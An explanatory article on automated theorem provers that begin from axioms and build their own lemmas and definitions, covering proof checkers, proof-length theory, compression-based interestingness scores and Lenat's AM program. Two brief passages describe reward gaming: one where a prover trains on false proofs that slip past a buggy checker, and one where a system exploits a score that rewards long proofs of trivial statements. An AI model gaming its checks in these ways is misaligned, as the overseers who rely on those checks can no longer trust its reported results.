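# Theorem provers that start from axioms and build their own library of lemmas and definitions

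## What it means to start from axioms and build a library

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Most provers that learn begin with a large body of human mathematics, either because they run on a language model trained on textbooks and papers or because they can cite theorems that mathematicians have entered into a computer. A smaller line of research studies provers that begin with only a short list of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules for reasoning from them. These provers train on the proofs they find, and some store results for use in later proofs. A few also introduce their own definitions.

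Researchers are interested in these provers partly because nobody knows how much of mathematics a machine could find from the rules alone. They also hope for progress that isn't limited by the supply of human mathematics, since such a prover generates its own training data and a mechanical check keeps out false proofs. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman et al., 2024) suggests that this might lead to a "completely compute-bound, self-improving agent" that discovers deep theories from basic axioms. This hope connects the subject to debates about recursive self-improvement, in which a system's gains in ability make its next gains easier to obtain. Achieving this depends largely on whether the provers can go beyond the concepts that people gave them.

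### A formal system small enough to write out

*Metamath* (Megill and Wheeler, 2019), a book about a computer language for writing and checking proofs, defines a formal system by four ingredients: symbols, syntax rules that fix which strings of symbols count as formulas, starting formulas called axioms, and inference rules that derive further formulas. A theorem is a formula that can be derived this way, so even 2 + 2 = 4 needs a derivation before it counts as one.

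Hilbert systems, which carry the name of the mathematician David Hilbert, are among the simplest examples. The version in Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, covers propositional logic, the logic of "if", "not", "and" and "or". It has three axioms:

- Ax1: A → (B → A)
- Ax2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- Ax3: (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The letters stand for any formulas, so each line is a schema, a template with infinitely many instances. By Ax1, a true statement remains true under an extra assumption. Ax2 distributes an assumption over an implication, and Ax3 turns "if there is no fire, there is no smoke" into "if there is smoke, there is fire". The only inference rule is modus ponens, which derives Y from X and X → Y.

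A → A is not an instance of any of the three schemas, so it needs a proof even though it is obvious. The five-step proof below follows *Theorem idALT* in the Metamath Proof Explorer, and a note there cites several logic textbooks that use the same steps.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → (A → A) | Ax1, with A for B |
| 2 | A → ((A → A) → A) | Ax1, with A → A for B |
| 3 | (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)) | Ax2, with A → A for B and A for C |
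| 4 | (A → (A → A)) → (A → A) | modus ponens on lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A → A | modus ponens on lines 1 and 4 |

The steps of the proof are easier to understand by working backwards from the conclusion, A → A. Ax2 is the schema to try, because substituting A for C turns its last part into A → A. Reaching that part by modus ponens requires two formulas: A → (B → A), which is an instance of Ax1 for any B, and A → B, for some suitable B. If B is A → A, the second formula is also an instance of Ax1. Any formula of the form D → A would work equally well as B, so there are infinitely many variants of this proof.

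A program looking for the proof must decide which axiom to use, which instance of it to take, and when to apply modus ponens. Ota and colleagues simplify the task by treating a proof as a sequence of operations on a stack, a pile of formulas that can be added to or removed from only at the top. Three operations each put an axiom schema on the stack. The fourth applies modus ponens to the top two formulas, using a standard matching procedure called unification to find the substitutions. The proof in the table then takes five moves: Ax1, Ax1, Ax2, modus ponens, modus ponens. With four possible moves at each point, there are at most 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of that length, which a computer can try in an instant. For proofs of twenty moves, the maximum is about 1.1 trillion.

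This Hilbert system is sound, meaning that every formula it derives is logically valid, and complete, meaning that every valid formula has a proof in it. But that proof may be long, and a search may not find it. Nobody has an efficient general method even for deciding which propositional formulas are valid. Learned provers are attempts to do well on the cases that matter without such a method.

### What a proof checker guarantees

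Checking the table is far easier than finding it. For each line, a program called a proof checker confirms that the formula matches the schema under the stated substitution, or that it follows by modus ponens from the lines cited. Megill and Wheeler say that the Metamath program is a checker and does not find proofs by itself. Its basic operation is to substitute strings of symbols for variables. Because the task is simple, different people have written more than a dozen Metamath checkers in different programming languages, and four of them check the main database.

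Lean, the proof system most popular among mathematicians, has a richer logic but a similar division of labor. A small kernel checks finished proofs, and the rest of the system helps produce them. According to Lean's documentation, bugs in the proof-producing tools do not threaten the system's soundness, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The same holds if the tool is a neural network. Its guesses may be wild and most may fail, but any that pass the check are proofs. This is the main attraction of formal mathematics for a system that trains on its own output, since a language model trained on its own informal arguments could absorb its mistakes.

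The guarantee has limits, though, because the checker is itself software. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including its kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels so that users can recheck a proof independently. One has a formal proof of consistency, which assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. If a prover trains on whatever the checker accepts, a bug that lets a false proof through would also affect training, because the false proof would count as a success and similar ones would become more likely.

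Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though any attempt to prove it would fail.

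Anyone who knows the convention can see the mistake here, but a mistake may go unnoticed when a statement rests on many definitions. The same post discusses a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its formal statement depends on roughly 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. A prover that invents its own definitions faces this problem in full, while one that works in propositional logic hardly faces it, since a reader can take in its theorems at a glance.

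A theorem can pass a proof checker without being worth having. For example, a checker accepts both A → A and (A → B) → (A → B), although the second is only a special case of the first. The value of a theorem therefore has to be judged some other way.

### Axioms, lemmas and definitions

Unlike the lemmas and definitions in a library, a new axiom can make unprovable statements provable. For example, if the schema A → B were added to the three above, any formula could be derived from any theorem by modus ponens. Lean therefore lets users print the axioms a theorem depends on, and the Lean Language Reference names the three that should normally appear.

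A lemma is a proved statement kept so that later proofs can cite it in one step. The Intuitionistic Logic Explorer's *Theorem id*, a page from a sister collection to the Metamath Proof Explorer, proves A → A in three lines instead of five. The first two lines are the two instances of Ax1 from the table. The third cites a stored result that A → C follows from A → B and A → (B → C). The proof of that result uses Ax2 once and modus ponens twice, and the citation replaces those three steps. Since anyone can put the steps back, lemmas don't change which statements are provable, but they can make proofs much shorter.

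A definition is a new name for an expression built from existing vocabulary. Ota and colleagues build all their formulas from two symbols, the arrow and ⊥ (falsity). They define ¬A as A → ⊥, "A or B" as (A → ⊥) → B, and "A and B" as (A → (B → ⊥)) → ⊥. Ax3 in the list above is shorthand for ((A → ⊥) → (B → ⊥)) → (B → A).

Logicians have two tests for a proper definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, L is the old language and L⁺ is L with the definition added. Conservativeness requires that every formula of L provable in L⁺ is already provable in L. Eliminability requires that every formula of L⁺ is provably equivalent in L⁺ to some formula of L. The encyclopedia gives an example in which defining "x is G" as "x is greater than 3 and less than 10" is harmless, but replacing 3 with a variable y produces a contradiction once ordinary arithmetic is in place. Since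 y may be any number, taking it to be 1 makes 5 a G, and taking it to be 7 makes 5 not a G.

A program that creates its own definitions needs a safeguard against bad ones, and not every proof language has one built in. The basic Metamath language, for instance, uses the same keyword for axioms and definitions, as Megill and Wheeler explain, so further checks or the people who maintain a database must keep definitions from acting as new axioms.

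Although lemmas and definitions make nothing new provable in the old vocabulary, they help people and programs find and state more in the time they have. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, the main library for Lean, written by more than 700 contributors. A proof that needs the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard tool of analysis, can cite it from Mathlib. Lemmas and definitions also depend on each other, since a definition saves little work until there are lemmas about the thing defined, and most of those lemmas would be unwieldy to state without the definition.

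### The five jobs of the loop

To build a library like this for itself from axioms, a prover would have to propose statements, search for proofs, train on the proofs it finds, decide which results to keep, and add new definitions. It would then repeat the cycle with the larger library.

The conjecturer is the part of a system that proposes statements to prove. Poesia and colleagues point out that this job has no counterpart in games such as chess and Go, which machines have mastered by playing against themselves. A game has a starting position and a rule for who has won, but axioms don't indicate which statement to attempt. Very easy statements teach a prover little, and the search for a proof of a false or very hard statement usually fails, so a useful conjecturer has to propose statements between these extremes and make them harder as the prover improves.

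Proof search relies on a policy, a learned function that gives each possible next proof step a probability. In the stack version of the Hilbert system, the policy would take the goal and the current pile as input and assign a probability to each of the four moves. Tree search explores several continuations from each position, with most of the computation going to the branches that look promising. Many systems add a value function, a learned estimate of how likely a position is to lead to a proof.

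To train on its own successful proofs, a prover turns each proof into examples and adjusts its network to make the steps that worked more probable. The proof of A → A gives five examples, one per move. Early in training there are few successes to learn from, so Ota et al. and Poesia et al. both use hindsight relabeling, which treats a failed search as a successful proof of whatever statements it reached. For example, a search that was trying to prove something else but reached A → A still contains a correct proof of A → A.

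A library that kept everything would be of little use, since each entry is one more option for the search to consider at every step. Deciding what to keep requires an interestingness measure, a score that determines which concepts or statements are worth developing. One candidate is compression. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) studies how to generate theorems from axioms without any goal, and it counts a formula as a valuable lemma if factoring out its proof makes a set of other proofs considerably more compact.

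Inventing definitions is harder to automate than choosing which lemmas to keep. One can judge a proved lemma by counting how often later proofs would use it, but a definition has no proof, and its value may become clear only after the system has developed some theory around it.

Most systems do only the first three jobs, and in many of them people do the proposing. *DreamProver* (2026), which presents a language-model system that does collect lemmas, says most existing provers treat each theorem largely in isolation. Minimo, by Poesia and colleagues, proposes its own conjectures but uses the same definitions and axioms throughout.

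### Four starting points

Claims that a prover learned "from scratch" are hard to compare, because researchers have removed human mathematics to very different degrees.

The strictest starting point is a set of axioms and a network whose internal numbers are set at random, so that its first choices are close to arbitrary. Ota and colleagues and Poesia and colleagues both start this way and use human-written problems only for testing. People still choose the logic, the axioms, the form in which the network receives a formula, and the rule for what counts as a useful theorem. The axioms themselves come from long human effort to find a small set from which the desired mathematics follows.

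Other systems start from axioms and an untrained network but practice on problems that people wrote. Poesia and colleagues place TacticZero and rlCoP in this group. Both learn by trial and error, without human proofs, but people have largely done the job of proposing statements before training starts. The problems are known to be provable, somebody thought them worth proving, and they use concepts that mathematicians had already found useful.

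A prover may also start with a library written by people, such as Mathlib. It can then cite hundreds of thousands of results, so part of its task becomes premise selection, which means picking the few results relevant to the goal. Any lemmas it adds extend a library whose main concepts people have already chosen. This is a sensible way to prove hard theorems, but a poor test of whether a machine could have arrived at those concepts itself.

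The last starting point is a language model pretrained on human mathematics, in textbooks, papers, online forums and formal proofs. The *DreamProver* agent uses such a model. Its lemma library may start empty, but the model's training data probably states the standard lemmas many times. When such a system produces a useful lemma, it is hard to tell whether it discovered the lemma or recalled it. Ota and colleagues exclude pretrained models for this reason. They argue that human knowledge is highly useful in practice but obscures how much an agent could discover from formal rules alone.

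Many current provers combine a pretrained model with a human library, and some don't fit any of these descriptions neatly. AlphaGeometry, a system for olympiad geometry problems, trained only on problems and solutions that a program generated from the axioms of geometry. But Poesia and colleagues note that this program included a solver built specially for geometry, so much of the human knowledge came from the solver's design.

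## Theory: how much lemmas and definitions shorten proofs, and what they cost

Since the 1930s, logicians in the field of proof theory have studied how much lemmas and definitions shorten proofs, and some of their answers are exact. But a shorter proof isn't always easier to find, because a larger library also gives the prover more options to search.

### Proofs with and without lemmas

In 1935 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen described the sequent calculus, a formal system in which using a lemma is a separate rule, called cut. If one proof derives a lemma A from some assumptions, and another derives C from A and further assumptions, the cut rule joins them into a proof of C from all the assumptions except A. Gentzen proved that every theorem of the system has a cut-free proof, which uses no lemmas, and his argument shows how to convert any proof into a cut-free one.

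The conversion replaces each lemma with simpler ones until none remain, so lemmas are in principle unnecessary. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, works through a lemma of the form B → D. The lemma's proof derives D from B, and a proof that uses the lemma has to prove B and then use D. One can therefore insert the proof of B into the lemma's proof and use the resulting proof of D directly. This leaves cuts on B and D, which are shorter than B → D, so the process eventually ends. Every formula in the resulting proof is part of the theorem, apart from the terms that replace its variables.

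Removing them can make a proof much longer. Suppose that P holds of 0, and that P(x) implies P(x + 1) for every x. If each use of the implication counts as a step, a direct proof of P(1024) takes 1,024 steps and can't skip any. Without the step from 500 to 501, for example, everything in the proof would still be true if P held up to 500 and failed from 501 onwards, so the proof could not establish P(1024).

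With lemmas, two uses of the implication give P(x) → P(x + 2), two uses of that lemma give P(x) → P(x + 4), and after nine lemmas and eighteen steps the prover has P(x) → P(x + 512). Two uses of this last lemma lead from 0 to 512 and from 512 to 1,024. The whole proof takes twenty steps, or a few dozen counting the logical moves that join them. Doubling the target adds two steps, so P(1,048,576) takes forty. Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts*, use the same family of theorems as their motivating example, and liken proofs without lemmas to unary notation for numbers and proofs with lemmas to binary. The saving depends on the variable x, because a lemma that said only P(0) → P(512) could not be reused to get from 512 to 1,024.

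Lemmas about other lemmas can save far more steps. Let Q(k) be the statement that P(x) implies P(x + 2ᵏ) for every x. Q(0) is the original implication, and Q(k) implies Q(k + 1) because two jumps of 2ᵏ make one jump of 2ᵏ⁺¹. So Q meets the same two conditions that P did, and the twenty steps that led to P(1024) now lead to Q(1024), which yields P(2¹⁰²⁴). A direct proof would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with 309 digits. The same trick works on Q, and each repetition takes a few dozen more steps and adds another level of exponent to the number reached.

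In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed how large savings of this kind can be in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". As Hetzl and colleagues state the result, some theorems have proofs of length n with cuts, but their shortest cut-free proofs have length 2ₙ, where 2₀ = 1 and each later term is 2 raised to the power of the one before. The sequence runs 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next term has 19,729 digits. Logicians call such growth non-elementary, because no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds it. *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity* explains that a better procedure than Gentzen's would not avoid this growth, because these theorems have no short cut-free proofs.

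Other changes to the rules can have a similar effect. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) cites a theorem of Aguilera and Baaz about a calculus with extra freedom to move quantifiers. The theorem shows that some cut-free proofs in this calculus are non-elementarily shorter than those in the standard calculus.

The philosopher George Boolos gave an example in his 1984 paper *Don't Eliminate Cut*. Aryal recounts that Boolos presented an inference that can be derived in a few pages using a handful of lemmas, and showed that a cut-free derivation would not fit in the physical universe.

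A prover would lose less by deleting its library than these theorems suggest. Cut elimination removes every intermediate statement, including those within a single proof. In a Hilbert system, every use of modus ponens relies on an intermediate statement, and deleting the library doesn't remove modus ponens. Replacing each citation of a lemma with its proof turns N lines into at most about 2ᴺ, which is exponential growth, as in the doubling example, but far less than a tower of exponentials.

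Aryal examined about 143,000 proofs in Mathlib for intermediate claims stated inside them. Only 17% of the proofs had any, and 74% of these claims were used only once, so they organized the proof without shortening it. Storing every repeated piece once would halve the length of only 2.1% of the proofs. But this count covers only exact repeats, so it misses general lemmas that a proof applies to different values, the kind that shortened the proof in the example above.

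Savings look much larger when they accumulate across a whole library. The theorem peano3 in the main Metamath database states that no natural number has 0 as its successor. Its proof has 2.53 × 10²² inference steps when written out from the axioms with every repetition included, but 3,647 when each distinct piece is written once (Wernhard 2026, *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures*).

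### What definitions save

Definitions have an elimination theorem too, and it is much easier to prove. If a proof uses a defined name r, short for the expression β, but ends in a statement without r, we can replace r by β in every line. The definition "r is equivalent to β" becomes "β is equivalent to β", which the old system can prove, and the other steps remain correct because the rules apply to any formula. The last line doesn't change because it never contained r, so we now have a proof of the same statement in the old vocabulary. This property is conservativity, one of the two tests from the previous section. The argument requires r to be a new name that does not appear in its own definition.

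Replacing defined symbols with their definitions can make expressions exponentially longer. For example, if D₁(x) is defined as x + x, and each later Dₙ(x) as Dₙ₋₁(x) + Dₙ₋₁(x), every definition is short, but Dₙ(x) unfolds into a sum of 2ⁿ copies of x. That is 1,024 copies for D₁₀ and over a billion for D₃₀.

Researchers in proof complexity, the study of how long proofs must be, have studied the same device in propositional logic. They call Hilbert systems like the one in the previous section Frege systems. In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a stronger version, extended Frege, using a rule that Grigori Tseitin had introduced in 1968. *Quantified propositional calculi and narrow implicit proofs* (2026) describes the rule as allowing a proof to introduce, for any formula φ, a new variable e and the axiom that e is equivalent to φ. This axiom in effect defines e, called an extension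 variable, as an abbreviation for φ.

The pigeonhole principle shows what extension variables can do. It states that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. In propositional logic, a variable p(i, j) stands for "pigeon i sits in hole j". Many automated provers use a simple system called resolution, and Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs of the principle must grow exponentially with n, a bound that *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) gives as 2 to a power proportional to n. But in 1976 Cook had found short proofs that add extension variables to resolution. They define q(i, j) as

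p(i, j) or (p(i, n) and p(n + 1, j)).

This describes a new arrangement without the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole the last pigeon was in. A short argument shows that if no two pigeons shared a hole before, none do now. Repeating this step n − 1 times leaves two pigeons and one hole, which is a contradiction. Each definition takes one line, but it mentions three variables of the previous arrangement, so unfolding the final definitions gives formulas with 3ⁿ⁻¹ variable occurrences, which is more than a billion for n = 20.

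Definitions have been proved to make some resolution proofs exponentially shorter, but it is only a conjecture that they can do the same for proofs in a full Frege system. The pigeonhole principle can't be used to prove the conjecture, because Samuel Buss found in 1987 that it also has short proofs in ordinary Frege systems. The main reason for believing the conjecture is an analogy with circuits. A circuit can compute a value once and use it many times, whereas a formula must repeat the whole computation at each use. In extended Frege, which allows definitions, proofs can in effect use circuits in place of formulas. Krajíček (2026), in *Extended Frege proofs, circuits and rewriting*, notes that unwinding a circuit into a formula can increase its size exponentially.

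Proving the conjecture requires finding formulas that have short extended Frege proofs and showing that they have no short Frege proofs. Researchers can show that formulas have no short proofs only for weaker systems. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) notes that strong lower bounds on proof length exist for Frege systems with a limit on how deeply "and" and "or" may alternate. The natural next target is the same system with added operations that count modulo a prime number. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) still treats a lower bound for that system as a goal, and Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a web page on open problems, listed it as open on December 5, 2026. A lower bound for full Frege systems would imply one for this weaker system, so the problem for full Frege systems is open too.

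Some other logics have theorems that need exponentially long proofs even with extension variables. Akbar Tabatabai (2026) proves this in *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* for logics that restrict, for instance, how often a proof may use an assumption. The same theorems have short proofs in a logic with additional rules.

For a learned prover, it matters whether a definition saves steps or shortens lines. Krajíček collects relations showing that a Frege proof needs at most polynomially more steps than an extended Frege proof, after allowing for the size of the theorem. Any exponential gap between the two would therefore be in the length of the lines. A neural network has to read those lines, so a definition could help it a great deal even if it saves few steps.

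In propositional logic, a prover that stores general lemmas may already get most of the shortening that definitions provide. It can cite a lemma with new formulas in place of its variables, which proof complexity calls the substitution rule. Theorems from the 1970s and 1980s show that a Frege system with this rule and an extended Frege system, which allows definitions, can simulate each other with at most a polynomial increase in proof size. Shorter proofs are therefore a weak reason to expect a prover to need its own definitions in a purely propositional experiment.

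### What a larger library costs a search

A long proof can be easier to find than a short one. In the example above, the 1,024-step proof of P(1024) takes no ingenuity because there is only one rule to apply, while the twenty-step proof requires someone to think of the doubling lemmas. Hetzl and colleagues note that automated provers typically produce proofs made only of material from the theorem itself, because this restriction makes the search practical. A prover that could use any formula as a lemma would have infinitely many to consider at every step.

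A library reduces that infinity to a finite list, but each lemma on the list still adds a move to try at every step. The stack version of the Hilbert system has four moves, so a proof of 11 moves is one of 4¹¹ = 4,194,304 sequences. If the prover also has 38 lemmas, the size of one library that a later section describes, and can put any of them on the stack in one move, it has 42 moves to choose from. There are then 42⁴ = 3,111,696 sequences of length four and 42⁵ = 130,691,232 of length five, so the lemmas shorten a blind search only if they cut the proof from 11 moves to four or fewer.

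If a search has b moves and adds m lemmas, a proof of length d must shrink to less than d × log b / log(b + m) for the lemmas to make the search smaller. For 4 moves and 38 lemmas, the factor is about 0.37. Because of the logarithm, the first lemmas added require the most shortening. Going from four moves to five requires proofs to be 14% shorter, while going from 41 to 42 requires less than 1%. With Mathlib's nearly 300,000 theorems, the factor would be about 0.11, and a proof of 100 moves would have to shrink to ten.

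A good policy changes this calculation, because the expected number of attempts depends on the probability it gives to the right moves. Suppose it gives the right move a probability of one half at every point. Then it needs about 2¹¹ = 2,048 attempts on average to produce the 11-move proof and about 2⁴ = 16 to produce the four-move proof, however many lemmas the library holds. But the policy has to learn when each lemma is useful. If it gives the right lemma a probability of only one in a thousand, a proof that cites two such lemmas takes at least a million attempts on average, and the prover would find the longer proof sooner. A new lemma therefore takes the most attempts to use just after the prover has stored it, before there are any examples of its use to train on.

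Premise selection ranks the stored results and passes only the best ones to the search, which reduces the number of options. If it passes 50 results out of 300,000 to a prover with four basic moves, there are about 8.5 million sequences four moves long, instead of about 8 × 10²¹. But it may leave out a result the proof needs, and then the search can't find that proof.

Gromov and Evdokimov (2026), in *Direct cognition problem*, survey several ways to select relevant facts from a large library. One method, SInE, cuts down a large theory for each problem before the search begins. Others learn from earlier proofs which facts are likely to matter, or rank statements during the search. Gromov and Evdokimov's own system archives every proof but keeps only a limited number of lemmas active in the search. They cite a 1990 study in which Steven Minton measured how checking whether stored knowledge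 applies can take more work than the knowledge saves.

Still, the benefits of well-chosen lemmas can outweigh the drawbacks even for provers that don't learn. Wernhard built a test set of 1,374 propositional theorems from Metamath, with all definitions unfolded, and generated lemmas from the three axioms. With these lemmas, Vampire, a leading automated prover, solved 94% of the theorems, up from 74%. The much smaller prover leanCoP went from 7% to 44%. The lemmas probably helped leanCoP more because they let it reuse a proved subgoal in new instances, which it doesn't do on its own.

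### Compression as a test of what to keep

One rule for deciding what to keep is compression, which favors whatever reduces the total length of the proofs and the library. Aryal gives an exact version for intermediate claims within a proof. A claim used u times, with a proof of size s, is worth naming when (u − 1) × s > u + 1. A claim used once never qualifies, one used twice needs a proof of size at least 4, and for one used ten times a proof of size 2 is enough.

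Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin proposed a broader version in their 2024 essay *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts towards an AI Mathematician*. They hypothesize that a good body of theorems is short to describe and only a few derivation steps from many other provable statements. This criterion counts theorems that nobody has proved yet. No one can list those theorems in advance, so a working system has to estimate a library's score from a sample, and the result depends on the sample.

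Hetzl and colleagues developed an algorithm that compresses proofs by, in effect, running Gentzen's procedure backwards. It starts from a finished cut-free proof and lists the values to which the proof applies its general assumptions. For P(1024), these are the numbers from 0 to 1,023. It then looks for a compact recipe, called a grammar, that generates the same list. One such grammar starts with 0 or 512, then adds 0 or 256, then 0 or 128, and so on down to 0 or 1, which takes twenty entries instead of 1,024. They proved that every grammar of this kind corresponds to some set of lemmas. The algorithm computes a bulky version of those lemmas, simplifies it, and builds the new proof. On the doubling family, it recovers the lemmas P(x) → P(x + 2ᵏ), and proof length grows linearly instead of exponentially.

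The algorithm needs the long proof as its input, so it could help a prover only with later theorems. There are many ways to compress even a small proof. In a demonstration with only nine values, the program found 693 grammars. All the lemmas it produces have the form "for all x", which can shorten a proof exponentially but not by a tower of exponentials. A reduction that large requires lemmas that alternate "for all" and "there exists", as the lemmas about Q do when written out in standard form. *The problem of Pi_2-cut-introduction* (2016) studies the simplest lemmas of this kind. *Introducing Quantified Cuts in Logic with Equality* (2014) extended the original method to logic with equality and ran it on a large set of proofs from the automated prover Prover9.

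A very small library can already shorten many proofs. Gromov and Evdokimov grew theorems from the three axioms of propositional logic without a goal and kept ten lemmas, favoring those that many proofs could share. The ten lemmas shortened all 30 proofs in an outside collection and saved 90 of 412 steps. Proving the lemmas takes 27 steps, so the net saving is 63. One lemma alone shortened 26 of the 30 proofs. But by the calculation above, adding ten options to four helps a search only if proofs shrink to about half their length, and these shrank by 22%. The units differ somewhat, since Gromov and Evdokimov count inference steps and not stack moves, but the library would probably make a blind search harder even though it compresses proofs well. Gromov and Evdokimov, too, report shorter proofs separately from any gain in search.

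Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) make the largest claim for compression in *Compression is all you need*. They argue that the mathematics people value is a tiny part of all valid deduction, and that it differs from the rest in how well nested definitions and lemmas compress it. Their simplest model is the decimal system. Writing 999,999 using only ones takes 999,999 symbols, but with names for 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000, it takes 54. A few names can shorten the number this much because the order of the ones doesn't matter. They prove that for arbitrary strings, where order does matter, even a polynomially growing supply of names shortens the worst cases only by a constant factor.

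They then compared the written length of about 460,000 Mathlib entries with their length after replacing every reference by what it stands for, down to Lean's basic vocabulary. The longest entry unfolds to about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. Unfolded length roughly doubles with each level of nesting, while the typical written length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at almost any depth. This fits the decimal model much better than the model of arbitrary strings. However, the figure of 10¹⁰⁴ counts every repetition, and the peano3 example shows how far such a number can fall when each distinct piece is counted only once. Mathlib's contributors also deliberately break long arguments into short entries, so some of the pattern may reflect their habits.

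Aksenov and colleagues suggest using such measurements to guide AI systems towards interesting mathematics. One of their scores compares an entry's unfolded length with its written length, and another compares the length of a theorem's proof with that of its statement. They combine the two with a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so that an entry scores higher if it supports other high-scoring entries. They admit that a system could exploit the second score, which rewards long proofs of short statements. For example, for a suitably enormous number k, the statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols is short, but every proof of it is extremely long. There are endless theorems like this, and few people would care about any particular one.

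Aksenov and colleagues expect that for a typical large unsatisfiable propositional formula (one that no assignment of truth values makes true), the shortest proof of unsatisfiability is exponentially long whatever definitions one adds. They appeal to the assumption that P ≠ NP, but the stronger assumption that NP ≠ coNP bears directly on proof length. It implies that no proof system has short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas.

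All these scores also depend on which proofs are compressed. Aksenov and colleagues used a library that people had built over years, but a prover that starts from axioms has only the theorems it has generated. If most of those are variants of A → (B → A), the lemmas that compress them best will also be about such variants. The prover would then score well for becoming efficient at proving theorems nobody wants, and training on the result could lead it to generate more of them.

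The scores in *Compression is all you need* assume a fixed set of definitions, and the paper leaves open whether a system could propose new ones efficiently enough to use them as a guide. It found little compression when it counted only Mathlib's definitions, and not its theorems, as named items. Yet one of its own examples of an entry that compresses a great deal is the filter, which brings many separate theorems about limits into one framework. A program that searched the older proofs for repeated passages would be unlikely to find filters, because those proofs deal with sequences, functions and infinite limits in different terms. The proofs have to be restated before their common form is visible, and nobody can restate them that way without the definition.

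## Early programs that invented concepts: AM, EURISKO and HR

AM, EURISKO and HR, programs from the 1970s to the 1990s, invented mathematical definitions by working from examples, without older proofs to compress. A program might find that some numbers have very few divisors, name those numbers, and look for other properties they share. None of the programs trained a policy on its own proofs, and only HR could use a prover. Most of the evidence about them comes from their developers' accounts of particular runs.

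### How AM got from sets to prime numbers

*AM*, Lenat's 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford University, describes a program that started with 115 simple concepts, such as set, union and equality, but no concept of number or proof. Each concept was a frame, a data structure with about 25 named slots for information such as its definition, examples, generalizations and algorithms. One slot held a "worth" between 0 and 1,000. Most slots were empty at first, and AM did nothing but choose a slot and try to fill it. This sometimes led it to create a new concept with empty slots of its own.

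Heuristics, rules of thumb in "if … then …" form, determined what AM did. Lenat gave their number as 250 in one part of the thesis, 242 in another, and 243 in a later account. A heuristic could fill a slot, create a concept, or add a task to the agenda, a list of things to do next. For example, if very few of the items tested had a property, one heuristic added the task of finding a weaker version of that property.

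AM always took the task with the highest priority. Each task came with reasons, and each reason had a rating R. The formula was

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …)/1000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C),

where A and F are fixed scores for the type of action and the slot, C is the worth of the concept, and the first factor can't exceed 1. In Lenat's example, the task is to check the examples of prime numbers, for four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The first factor is then 0.648. With scores of 100 for the action, 700 for the slot and 800 for the concept, the second is 630, so the priority is 408. Lenat had written the formula as a first guess and expected to revise it, but it worked well enough that he left it alone.

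The thesis lists 256 tasks from a run that Lenat considered perhaps AM's best. These are the ones that led to prime numbers. A "bag" is a collection in which order doesn't matter but repetitions count.

| Task | What AM did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 41–42 | found almost no examples of equality, so weakened its definition | "same size" |
| 44 | looked for one standard object of each size | natural numbers, as bags of identical marks |
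| 45–52 | restricted operations on bags to these new bags | addition, subtraction and others |
| 57 | replaced each element of one bag with a whole second bag, then merged them | multiplication |
| 90 | inverted multiplication | all the ways to write a number as a product |
| 144 | merged the factors from all those products | divisors |
| 149–152 | grouped numbers by how many divisors they have | numbers with exactly two divisors |

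The user then told AM to call the last group "primes". None of the steps in the table is specific to number theory, and AM applied the same operations (weakening, restricting, inverting and looking for extreme cases) to many other concepts. It reached multiplication in four different ways, which raised the concept's worth.

AM checked its conjectures on examples and proved nothing. It found that each of 17 stored numbers could be written as a product of primes in exactly one way. The general rule failed for 0 and 1, so AM restricted it to numbers greater than 1, which gives the theorem that every such number has a unique prime factorization. AM arrived in a similar way at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. By 1976 mathematicians had long since proved unique factorization but had not proved Goldbach's conjecture, and AM could not distinguish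 the two cases.

AM also accepted a false conjecture. It had one concept for multiplying perfect squares and another for multiplication that results in a perfect square. It had only a few examples of the second, all of which seemed to involve squares, so it concluded that the concepts were the same and merged them. They are different, since 2 × 8 = 16 is a perfect square but neither 2 nor 8 is. Lenat remarks that the mistake did AM no harm, but in a library whose entries are cited in later proofs, a mistake like this could invalidate every proof that relies on it.

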